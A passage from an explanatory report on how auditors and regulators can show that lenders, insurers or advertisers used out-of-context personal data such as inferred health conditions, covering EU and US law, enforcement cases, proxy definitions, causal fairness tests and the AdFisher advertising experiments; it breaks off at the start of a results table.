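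The Commission puts the burden of proof on the company, which holds the records of where its data came from. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that enforce the Act, can demand documents and technical information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. This would generally include a large AI developer's chatbot with memory. The Office can order the company to give it access to the system and explain how it works. National authorities generally still supervise systems that banks themselves provide.

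Bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the national authority. An independent researcher or a refused applicant gets none of these powers.

The same regulation partly addresses where an auditor would get data on who has diabetes. Developers and deployers may process special categories of data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. But the permission covers only biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination, and an out-of-context use need not involve any of these. The developer or deployer also must not pass the data to other parties or let them access it, which makes the permission much less useful for an outside audit.

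### Enforcement up to December 2026

The social scoring ban has applied since February 2, 2025, but sources disagree about when authorities could enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2, 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2, 2026. Both dates have a basis, because the rules on penalties took effect in 2025 and the chapter containing most investigative powers took effect a year later. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

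Enforcement started slowly. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of the 27 on the Commission's list. At about the same time, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no enforcement action over social scoring. In September 2026, Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen) announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first supervision of prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing among other sectors. The agency is responsible for five prohibitions, including the one on social scoring, so this is evidence of supervision in general rather than of a social scoring case.

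When the European Commission consulted member states for its first review of the prohibitions, most saw no need to change the list, and many said they had too little experience to judge it. The Digital Omnibus then banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026, and left the social scoring ban unchanged.

A delay in the AI Act matters more to an auditor of credit models. The Act classes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so their developers will have to document their data and how they manage it. The European Union postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Until then, an authority can ask for records that the Act does not yet require developers to keep.

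### Purpose limitation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a broader rule that applies whether or not AI or scores are involved. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organization may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a clear link between this principle and limb (i) of the social scoring ban.

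Article 6(4) explains how to judge compatibility when the new use rests on neither consent nor a specific law. The organization must consider at least:

- any link between the original and the new purpose
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organization
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
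- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes

If a pharmacy sold purchase records to a lender, the sale would very likely fail the test. Filling a prescription has little to do with setting an interest rate, customers deal with a pharmacist in confidence, the data concerns health, and customers may be refused loans as a result. Replacing names with codes would not help much, since the lender has to match the records to applicants.

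The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule in 2022 in a case about Digi, a Hungarian internet provider that had copied customer records into a test database to fix a fault. The Court asked whether the original and new purposes had a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link, and whether the new use departed from what subscribers could legitimately expect. Fixing errors in a subscriber database has such a link to serving subscribers, but using prescription records for credit scoring has no comparable link to filling prescriptions.

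The GDPR treats reusing personal data for statistics as compatible with the purpose it was collected for, if there are suitable safeguards. A lender that described model training as statistics would have a weak argument, because the law's recitals (its introductory explanatory paragraphs) exclude statistics that support decisions about particular people.

An auditor applying this rule has to establish the data's original purpose and how it was later processed. The auditor doesn't have to show that the data changed a decision, since "processing" includes storing and consulting it. A lender that bought pharmacy records, fed them to a model and found them useless would still have to justify buying and using them. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar approach to a fraud register at the country's tax administration. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority found the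 register unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose, which are defects in the processing itself.

The law also gives fairly good access to the information needed for this check. People can ask an organization why it processes their data, who received it and, if it came from elsewhere, what is known about its source. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need and inspect the equipment. The weak point is again a broadly worded purpose, such as "sharing with partners" in the pharmacy's privacy notice, which an authority would have to reject as not specific enough.

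### Illness that nobody declared

The GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice has repeatedly held that this prohibition covers inferences, so it protects a person even if a model could only infer their illness.

In 2022, the Court considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests for publication online. The declarations could include a spouse's or partner's name. Because a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation from the name, the Court treated publishing it as processing sensitive data. In a 2023 judgment about Meta, the Court extended this reasoning to records of visits to websites and apps. If such records reveal sensitive information, the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the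 information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it.

The case closest to the lender example is *Lindenapotheke* (2024). A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor sued over the handling of customers' order data. The Court held that the name, delivery address and product details were health data, because someone could link a medicine and its uses to an identifiable person. This held even though the customer was only probably the person who would take the medicine. Glucose test strips are not medicines, but the same reasoning seems to cover them. If so, the Consumer Credit Directive bars a consumer lender from using those purchases to assess an applicant.

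These rulings require an auditor to show only that the data permits a conclusion about health. A strong association between test strips and diabetes would be good evidence, and the auditor would not have to find the conclusion inside the model or show that it influenced the loan. The limits of this low threshold are unclear, because almost any detailed shopping history reveals something about someone's health, and the Court has not said how weak an association must be before the data stops being sensitive.

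### The right to an explanation

Evidence of influence is relevant to a different part of the GDPR. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the lending decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected this in 2023, and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, only the bank would have a duty to explain the decision, and it would lack the information the agency holds.

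A 2025 judgment about Dun & Bradstreet Austria dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which personal data had been used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a statement of influence. An applicant could learn from such an explanation that the lender would have approved the loan without the test strips.

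The applicant still has to rely on the company's account, with no right to query the model to check it. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The right also applies only to decisions that are automated in the sense of Article 22, so it may not cover a lender whose staff seriously reconsider each score. Proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

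### Google and the sleep apnea advertisements

An early Canadian case shows how investigators can prove that personal information influenced a model's output without inspecting the model. A man searched online for devices that treat sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. He then saw advertisements for these devices on websites unrelated to health, and complained to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada.

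The office published its findings in January 2014. Its staff had reproduced the effect by browsing for sleep apnea devices and then visiting unrelated sites, where advertisements for the devices appeared. Google explained the mechanism, which it called remarketing. When someone visited an advertiser's website, the advertiser could use a cookie, a small file that identifies a browser, to add that browser to a list and show it advertisements elsewhere. Google's rules barred advertisers from doing this on the basis of health, and Google promised in its privacy policy not to associate cookies with health categories. It acknowledged that some advertisers had broken the rules.

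The form of consent that Canadian privacy law requires depends on how sensitive the information is. The federal privacy commissioner's office accepted opt-out consent for ordinary behavioral advertising but held that using health information required express consent, which Google did not have. Google agreed to improve its monitoring of advertisers, its automated review and its staff training by June 2014.

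The proof combined the browsing test, which showed that advertisements changed after health-related activity changed, with Google's explanation, which made coincidence implausible. Anyone could run the test, because it required only opening a browser, creating a history and looking at the result. Testing a lender the same way would require invented applicants, which an auditor usually cannot send in without the lender's permission or a regulator's order.

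### General Motors and insurance prices

In the General Motors case, the evidence was mostly about where data went. GM offered a feature called Smart Driver through OnStar, its connected-car service, and promoted it as a way for drivers to assess their own driving. In March 2024, Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times that data from the feature was reaching insurers through data brokers. One driver, who leased a Chevrolet Bolt, said his premium had risen by 21 percent, and an insurance agent told him that his file at the broker LexisNexis was a factor. He requested the file and received more than 130 pages, which recorded the times, distances, and any speeding or hard braking for 640 trips.

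The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against GM and a proposed settlement in January 2025. The complaint alleged that GM had used a misleading enrollment process, had collected some drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds, and had sold location and driving data without informed consent. Buyers included consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices and refuse coverage. The final order, which the FTC approved in January 2026, bans GM from giving such data to these agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must generally get express consent before collecting or sharing data from connected cars, and must let drivers obtain and delete their data.

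Insurers can also lawfully use speeding data to raise a premium, as in the European Commission's example of a driver whose premium is based on data from a device in the car. That driver chose an insurer that monitors speeding, whereas GM's customers, according to the FTC, thought they were getting feedback on their driving.

The FTC brought its case against GM under its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It had to show what data GM collected, what GM told drivers and who bought the data, all of which it could investigate by demanding records from companies. Higher premiums helped show that drivers were harmed, but the FTC did not have to measure how much one instance of hard braking added to anyone's bill. Because GM settled, no court tested the allegations.

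American law gave the Bolt driver access to more information than many people have. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers see their files at reporting agencies. It also requires an insurer that charges more even partly because of a report to tell the customer and name the agency that supplied it. The driver could establish from these records that the trips were in his file and that the file had contributed to a higher premium. He would have needed access to the insurer's pricing model to separate the effect of his hard braking from that of everything else in the file, and the Act does not provide that access.

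## Redundant encodings and proxies

Deleting the diagnosis column before training a model does not keep illness out of a lender's decisions if the same information is present elsewhere in the data, which is called a redundant encoding. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this approach "fairness through blindness" and explains that it fails because a model that cannot look up the protected information can apply another test that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". On Facebook, for example, deleting the fields for a user's sex and sexual interests would almost certainly not hide that a man is gay, since an informal study had found that his male friends' preferences predict his own. The paper also mentions life insurers, who were experimenting in 2010 with data on food purchases and exercise habits as a cheaper alternative to blood and urine tests.

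Barocas and Selbst (2016) argue in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that discrimination by data mining is almost always an unintended result of using the algorithm, which makes its source hard to identify or to explain to a court.

### How weak signals add up

One purchase, such as test strips, can give an illness away, but a model can also manage without any single telling item. Suppose the lender has many yes/no features, such as whether an applicant buys diet drinks, and each one matches Z (whether the applicant has diabetes) 60 percent of the time. Suppose also that the features make their mistakes independently of one another. A model can then take a majority vote. With an odd number n of features, the vote is right with probability

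Σ C(n, k) · 0.6^k · 0.4^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The result is 68 percent for 5 features, 85 percent for 25 and 98 percent for 101.

When a condition is rare, a vote that is right 85 percent of the time can still flag mostly people who don't have it. If 100 of 1,000 applicants have diabetes, the vote over 25 features flags about 85 of them and about 138 of the other 900, so only 38 percent of the flagged applicants have diabetes. With 101 features, that share rises to 84 percent.

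The calculation depends heavily on the columns being independent. If the 25 columns are really five signals, each recorded five times, the vote is right only 68 percent of the time. Real features overlap a great deal, so Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023), in *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, tested the textbook argument on the medical records of 5.2 million American patients. They trained models to predict race, first from names and neighborhoods and then with more than 1,000 further features, including diagnoses, insurance plans and vital signs. The extra features raised performance only from 0.893 to 0.907, measured as the chance that a model ranks a random member of a racial group above a random non-member, averaged over the groups.

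This is good evidence that more data does not always bring certainty. It is weaker evidence that deleting a field works, because names and neighborhoods already revealed a lot about race before the other features were added. Race is also harder to predict from medical records than diabetes would be. Other work that Cheng and colleagues review found stronger encodings in unexpected places. Models could distinguish Black from white patients using clinical notes, scoring up to 0.83 on the same kind of measure, while more than 40 physicians given the same notes could not. In Boston mortgage data, the ordinary inputs to credit pricing predicted race better than ZIP codes did.

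A lender cannot find every redundant encoding by checking columns one at a time. Suppose product code 7 means test strips at one pharmacy chain and shampoo at another. The code alone may be a weak predictor of diabetes, and so may the chain's name, but the two together identify the buyers of test strips.

### What deleting the field can still achieve

Deletion can still make decisions less unequal. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 6 percent, and 8 percent of diabetic borrowers default compared with 4 percent of the others. If the lender uses a model whose only input is the diagnosis, it refuses every diabetic applicant and nobody else. The refusal rates differ by 100 percentage points even though the default rates differ by only 4, because the cut-off falls between the two groups' predicted risks. Without the diagnosis, the model would predict the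 same risk for every applicant, so the lender would treat both groups alike.

In *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, Höltgen and Oliver (2025) find that dropping a protected field can reduce disparities with almost no loss of accuracy, because many different models often predict about equally well and some treat groups more equally than others. For example, they find that an Austrian system for assigning unemployed people to job training, which used gender as an input, would have performed as well and been fairer without it. So a lender has reason to delete the diagnosis column, though deleting it may not be enough.

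### What makes something a proxy

People often use "proxy" for a feature that stands in for a deleted one, but they disagree about what the term means. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks the competing definitions into seven elements. In the table, P is the suspected proxy, here the purchase of test strips.

| Element | Meaning | In the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | P predicts Z | Buyers of test strips are likely to have diabetes |
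| Proxy use | P affects the decision | Changing the purchases changes some decisions |
| Target unused | The model does not use Z itself | There is no diagnosis column |
| Bottom-line impact | Decisions are associated with Z | The lender refuses diabetic applicants more often |
| Consequential use | Using P causes that impact | The gap in refusals shrinks without the purchase data |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses P because P predicts Z | The purchases matter only as a sign of illness |
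| Substitution | The model uses P because it cannot use Z | The purchases would matter less if the diagnosis column came back |

Tschantz calls the last three second-order relations because in each, one relationship brings about another. They are harder to test. To test for consequential use, for example, the auditor must remove P and see whether the association between decisions and illness weakens, and the result can depend on whether the auditor deletes the value, replaces it with an average or retrains the model.

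Datta and colleagues require capacity and use. Tschantz reads the definition by the law professors Prince and Schwarcz (2020) as capacity-induced use, meaning that the feature is used because of its capacity. The two definitions agree about test strips if the purchases predict default only through the illness. In the example of 1,000 applicants, suppose 80 of the 100 diabetic applicants and 9 of the other 900 buy strips, and the default rate is 8 percent for diabetic applicants and 4 percent for the others, whether or not they buy strips. Buyers then default at a rate of 7.6 percent and everyone else at 4.1 percent, so a model without the diagnosis can predict default better by counting the purchase against an applicant. If the model also has the diagnosis, the purchase adds no information about default.

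Suppose the lender also sees each applicant's existing debts, and one column records monthly installments on an insulin pump. The model treats $100 owed on a pump the same as $100 owed on a car. The column is strongly associated with diabetes and affects decisions, so it meets the first definition. It fails the second, because the model would use the column the same way if the column had nothing to do with illness. If an auditor reports "a proxy for diabetes" without saying which definition they used, readers can't tell which of these situations the auditor found.

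The first definition can give odd results. Tschantz's example is a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele, used to predict sickle cell anemia. The allele is associated with race and the prediction depends on it, so the definition counts it as a proxy for race, yet few people would say the model is using it as a stand-in for race. The narrower definition avoids this result but requires the auditor to show why a model uses a feature, which is much harder than showing that it does.

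A check could also require bottom-line impact, meaning a difference in overall outcomes between groups, before it flags a model. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission follows a similar policy when it decides whether to bring a case. But a lender can equalize its refusal rates by also turning down enough healthy applicants, as in the earlier example. Dwork and colleagues make a similar point about an advertiser who treats people with HIV equally as a group while singling out those with AIDS.

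Tschantz does not choose one definition and treats the elements as reasons that add up, with no fixed cut-off. For a check on out-of-context use, the definition with capacity and use is the better starting point because an auditor can measure what it describes. The pump installments, like income, are then left to whoever judges whether the effect is acceptable.

### One-way and two-way association

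The first choice in measuring capacity is whether to require prediction in one direction or both. One-way prediction requires only that Z can be predicted from P. In the perfect case, there is a function f such that Z = f(P) for everyone in the population. Perfect two-way association also requires a function g such that P = g(Z), so that each determines the other.

Tschantz illustrates the difference between two-way and one-way associations with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. The association between sex and locker room is two-way because each reveals the other. The association between sex and locker number is one-way because the number reveals the person's sex, but sex does not reveal which of many lockers the person has.

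Requiring only one-way prediction would flag models for information they ignore, although it seems the more natural choice because the worry is that a model will infer Z. The lender described earlier holds full pharmacy histories but decides only on total monthly spending. A full history predicts diabetes very well, and replacing one history with another can change the decision. If those two conditions were enough, this lender would be using a proxy for diabetes, and so would almost any lender whose inputs were detailed enough to reveal the illness. Under the two-way requirement, the full history does not count as a proxy, because knowing that someone has diabetes does not tell anyone what else they bought.

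Perfect association is rare, so Datta and colleagues use a graded version called normalized mutual information:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the quantity the auditor is testing. H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty about something, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who knows X, H(X|Z) is the reverse, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about the pair. The score is 1 when X and Z determine each other and 0 when they are independent.

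Suppose X and Z are yes/no variables, each answer is equally common, and X matches Z 90 percent of the time. Knowing either one leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other, and these two uncertainties add up to 0.938 bits. The uncertainty about the pair is 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits, so d = 1 − 0.938/1.469, or about 0.36. The table gives the scores for other match rates, including those of the majority votes over 25 and 101 features.

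| How often X matches Z | d(X, Z) |
|---|---|
| 60 percent (one weak feature) | 0.01 |
| 84.6 percent (vote over 25) | 0.24 |
| 90 percent | 0.36 |
| 97.9 percent (vote over 101) | 0.74 |
| 100 percent | 1 |

A reader who took 0.36 to mean "weak" would therefore dismiss a proxy that is right nine times out of ten. Accuracy can also mislead, by making an uninformative rule look strong. If only one applicant in ten has diabetes, a rule that always predicts "no diabetes" is right 90 percent of the time, but its score is 0 because its predictions give no information about which applicants have diabetes.

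The score also depends on the population. Buying test strips scores 0.47 among the original 1,000 applicants, but 0.05 once glucose tracking has become a fitness trend. Tschantz imagines a correlation that is absent worldwide, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. An employer in Atlanta and a company selling the same hiring model worldwide could then disagree about whether the model contains a proxy, and each could be right about its own population.

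Two-way association can also miss variables that reveal personal information. With 100 lockers in each room and equal numbers of men and women, a locker number reveals a person's sex perfectly but scores only 0.13, because most of the information in it is unrelated to sex. Tschantz reports from correspondence that Datta and colleagues do not count the locker number as a proxy, but say a model can use it to compute the room, which is one. This answer works only if the auditor also tests the intermediate quantities a model computes, since an auditor who scored only the input columns would miss the room.

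The formula also lacks a threshold. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) notes that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation has to be before it is worrisome, or how relevant a feature has to be to justify using it anyway. A threshold close to zero would catch nearly everything, since most interesting facts about people are at least slightly correlated. Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing" and call almost any feature they liked a proxy.

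### Insurance scores as stand-ins for race

The US Federal Trade Commission faced these problems when Congress asked it whether the credit-based scores that car insurers use act as a proxy for race. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) used data from five insurers with 27 percent of the market in 2000, according to the trade publication insideARM. Insurers' models do not include race, so the Commission obtained data on race from the Social Security Administration.

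First, the scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group, so they were not solely a proxy for race and ethnicity. If they had been, they could have predicted claims only by separating the groups.

Second, credit scores can act as a proxy for group membership only if the groups differ in average claims once other risk factors are taken into account. For bodily injury coverage, insurers paid out 48 percent more for African Americans than for non-Hispanic whites, and 25 percent more for Hispanics. For damage to other people's property, only Asians had significantly higher claims. Their credit scores were similar to those of the population as a whole, so the scores could not act as a proxy for being Asian.

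The third question is how much predictive power the scores lose when the model also includes each customer's race, ethnicity and neighborhood income. A score that was a proxy for race should matter less once race is included, just as test strips stop mattering once the lender's model includes data on who has diabetes. The table shows how using the scores changed each group's average predicted risk.

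| Group | Scores alone | Scores with the added controls |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans | +10.0% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The FTC measured the proxy effect as the gap between the columns, which was 1.1 percentage points for African Americans and 0.7 for Hispanics. The effect was largest in comprehensive coverage, which includes theft. For that coverage, the lowest-scoring tenth of customers posed 1.95 times the risk of the highest-scoring tenth without the controls, and 1.74 times with them. The Commission advised caution about this result because its data lacked a good measure of how such risks vary by location. Other variables had proxy effects of similar proportions. For example, a measure of local accident risk raised African Americans' predicted risk by 5.4 percent without the controls, and by 4.7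 percent with them.

The report drew immediate criticism. Pamela Jones Harbour, the only one of the five commissioners to vote against it, distrusted the data and thought the method fell short of the Commission's standards. Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center said in a Consumer Federation of America statement (2007) that the FTC had downplayed its own findings on race. Consumer Reports' *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007) objected that people with spotless driving records could pay more because of their credit.

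The dispute is partly about definitions. Wu objected to the scores' bottom-line impact, and the FTC's own figures support that objection. Using the scores raised African Americans' predicted risk by a tenth, and the Commission could not build an alternative score that narrowed the gaps and still predicted claims well. The proxy effect of 1.1 points measures only how much of the scores' usefulness comes from their association with race, which is close to what Prince and Schwarcz ask, and finding that it is small does not lower anyone's premium.

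The third test also depends on the model dropping the stand-in once it can use the original variable, but Tschantz points out that some methods spread the weight over both. If two columns are identical, ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives each of them half the weight that either would get alone. An auditor could then conclude that either column is a proxy for the other, depending on which one the auditor added later.

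The Commission ran the test on models it had built itself. The results show how much the scores could gain from their association with race in that data, but they cannot show how a particular insurer's pricing model used the scores.

### Strong proxies and biased labels

The FTC treated the insurers' claims records as an accurate measure of risk. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the recorded outcomes are biased against a group. A lender could have this problem if its staff had been quicker to record a default for diabetic customers who paid late than for other late-paying customers. Ceccon and colleagues used seven datasets, including income records and chest X-rays. In the training data, they changed some or all of a disadvantaged group's positive labels, such as a high income or a disease visible on an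 X-ray, to negative. They then tested the models on unaltered data.

They measured proxy strength by training a separate classifier to predict the protected attribute from the other features. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They measured harm as the gap between groups in the share of actual positive cases a model correctly identified.

| Data and attribute | Proxy strength | Gap with original labels | Gap with all positive labels in the group changed |
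|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Income (Adult dataset), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Where the proxies were strong, the models learned from the biased labels to treat the group differently. In the employment data, the proxies were too weak for this, and the biased labels lowered detection for both groups. Removing the features most correlated with the protected attribute, one at a time, also reduced the effect of the biased labels. This supports treating strong proxies as a warning sign, especially when there is reason to distrust the recorded outcomes.

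The X-ray results also show the limit of that warning, which is that an association establishes only what information a model could use. The images revealed gender almost perfectly throughout, but the gap in detecting disease was 1 percentage point for models trained on the original labels and 48 points for models trained on the altered ones. Measuring only how well the images predict gender would have given all of these models the same score. Finding out whether a model uses the information requires changing it and seeing whether the decision changes.

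## Testing whether a piece of information changes a decision

To find out whether an applicant's diabetes affects a loan decision, an auditor can ask what the decision would have been without it. This question has two meanings. The auditor can change the record, for example by deleting purchases of test strips from the application and running the model again with everything else the same. Or the auditor can imagine the same applicant without diabetes, who would have bought no test strips but might also have worked longer hours and earned more.

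Deleting a piece of information can affect a decision differently from changing the fact it reveals. Suppose a lender takes an applicant's income in thousands of dollars, subtracts 5 if the applicant buys diabetes test strips, and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant with diabetes earns $36,000, buys strips and scores 31. Deleting the purchase from the record raises the score only to 36, which is still too low. But if diabetes has reduced the applicant's earnings by $8,000 a year, the same person without diabetes would have earned $44,000, bought no strips, scored 44 and got the loan.

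An auditor can test the effect of changing a person's record just by running the model. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the inputs given to a program. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the true features affect each other, so the auditor doesn't need a theory of how diabetes affects earnings. The auditor would need such a theory to work out what the model would output if the person's health were actually different.

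### Observing a value and setting it

Past records cannot replace either kind of change. Tschantz distinguishes conditioning on a value, which means looking at the people who happen to have it, from intervening, which means setting the value regardless of what would normally determine it. Setting P to p is usually written do(P = p).

The earlier lender decides on income alone and refuses 40 of 100 diabetic applicants and 180 of the 900 others. As before, 80 of the diabetic applicants and 9 of the others buy test strips. Suppose that buyers and non-buyers within each group have the same distribution of incomes. The lender refuses 38 percent of the buyers and 20 percent of everyone else, although its model never uses purchases. If an auditor edits every application to show a purchase, the overall refusal rate stays at 22 percent. So Pr(refusal | P = 1) is 0.38, while Pr(refusal | do(P = 1))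 is 0.22. The gap between buyers and non-buyers comes entirely from the association between buying strips, illness and income.

### Causal paths from the illness to the decision

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines discrimination using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. It describes two ways an evaluator might view the paths from Z to a decision.

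A skeptic objects to every path unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a variable that Z affects in a way people accept. In the standard example, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts department choice as a resolving variable doesn't object to that path. For the lender, income could be a resolving variable. The skeptic would still object to a path from diabetes through test strips to a refusal, which Kilbertus and colleagues call unresolved discrimination.

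A more benevolent evaluator allows every path unless it passes through something that the evaluator has labeled a proxy. A model with output R then shows no proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′ of the proxy P.

This intervention changes the person's purchases and everything those purchases cause, not just the entries in a file. Suppose test strips cost an applicant $600 a year, reducing their savings by $600, and the lender's model uses only savings. Editing the pharmacy field doesn't change the score, because the model doesn't use that field. But buying the strips lowers the applicant's savings, which lowers the score, so the model fails the definition.

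Suppose a linear model computes the score λ_P·P + λ_X·X, where P is pharmacy spending, X is savings, and each dollar of P changes X by β dollars. The total effect of P disappears only if λ_P = −λ_X·β, which makes the score λ_X·(X − βP). Here β is −1, so the lender has to add the pharmacy spending back to the applicant's savings. To do that, it must read the pharmacy record, which a rule based on where data came from would forbid.

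Both definitions require a person to decide which variables are resolving and which are proxies, and both assume a correct causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data on people and outcomes cannot, in general, show whether a protected attribute reaches the prediction only through an accepted variable. They construct two causal scenarios that produce exactly the same data and the same best predictor, though this condition holds in only one of them. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, warns that a model that looks fair under an assumed graph can be unfair in use if the graph leaves out an unmeasured common cause.

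### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea of changing the person to each individual. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person with features x and protected information z, and every alternative value z′,

P(Ŷ_{Z←z}(U) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ_{Z←z′}(U) = y | X = x, Z = z)

U stands for unobserved background factors, such as talent or luck. The subscript Z←z′ means that Z is set to z′ and everything Z causes changes accordingly.

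Suppose income in thousands is 44 − 8Z + U, where Z is 1 for someone with diabetes and 0 otherwise. The applicant has diabetes and earns 36, so U must be 0. The evaluator then sets Z to 0, keeps U the same, and recalculates. The income is now 44, the strips are gone, and the score rises from 31 to 44, so the lender's model is not counterfactually fair to this applicant.

Kusner and colleagues want a test for individuals because an average can hide effects on them. A model could favor half the people with an illness and penalize the other half equally, and the average effect would be zero.

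A predictor always passes if it uses only things that Z does not affect. If Z is diabetes, that could rule out income, savings and employment, which few people want lenders to ignore. Kusner and colleagues mention versions that allow selected paths, but using them again requires judging which paths are acceptable.

The definition can also be a reason to use the protected information. In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices on car color alone overcharges people of that race. An insurer that also uses race in a linear model can separate the two reasons for buying a red car and charge only for aggression.

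Kusner and colleagues tried the approach by predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. The prediction error was 0.873 for a model that used everything, 0.894 for one that left out race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. They tested the ordinary models for unfairness by simulating students from a causal graph in which an unobserved "knowledge" variable affects all the grades, and a different graph might have given a different result.

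No experiment can fully check such a graph. Suppose half of people with diabetes work full-time, and so do half of people without it. The illness might change nobody's hours, or it might make every full-time worker go part-time and every part-time worker go full-time. Even a trial that assigned diabetes at random would produce the same figures in both cases, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the illness.

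Another objection, from *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), is that an evaluator must first choose which alternative worlds to consider. "Without diabetes" could mean that the applicant never developed it, or developed it last month and has not yet lost any income. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also produces equal outcomes across groups, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal outcomes counterfactually fair. If so, much of the causal modeling adds little to a comparison of approval rates.

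Changing the record is usually the better test for out-of-context use. The complaint is that the lender consulted health information. An applicant whose illness has lowered their income may have no such complaint about a lender that reads only the income. Changing the person answers a broader question about fairness, but it requires assumptions that an auditor often can't defend.

### Experiments on Google's advertisements

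An outsider can test a live system by creating simulated users who differ in one respect. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) describes tests of Google using a program called AdFisher, which opens browsers with no history and randomly assigns them to two groups. In one experiment, half of the browsers visited 100 popular websites about substance abuse while the other half waited. All of them then collected the ads Google showed on the Times of India website.

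The design must account for a system that keeps changing. Advertisers adjust their bids by the hour, and browsers compete for the same advertising budgets, so the observations are not independent. The researchers could also run only ten browsers at a time. They ran 100 blocks of ten, split each block at random, and compared browsers only within the same block. Datta writes in *Privacy through Accountability* that seven earlier studies of targeted advertising either did not test for statistical significance or relied on assumptions or correlations that could not establish a cause.

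AdFisher can detect differences in advertisements without anyone guessing in advance which ones will differ. It trains a classifier on 900 of the browsers to tell from the advertisements alone which group a browser was in, then measures the classifier's accuracy on the other 100. A permutation test checks whether this accuracy could be luck. If the website visits had no effect, shuffling the group labels should give similar accuracy. In one block of ten browsers, there are 252 ways to choose the five that visited the websites. If the real labels gave higher accuracy than all the others, the p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if the visits had no effect) would be 1/252, or 0.4 percent. Ten test blocks allow about 10²⁴ arrangements, so the program sampled a million of them.

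The table shows some of the results from May 2014.

| Difference between the groups | Classifier accuracy | Most telling advertisements |
|---|---|---|
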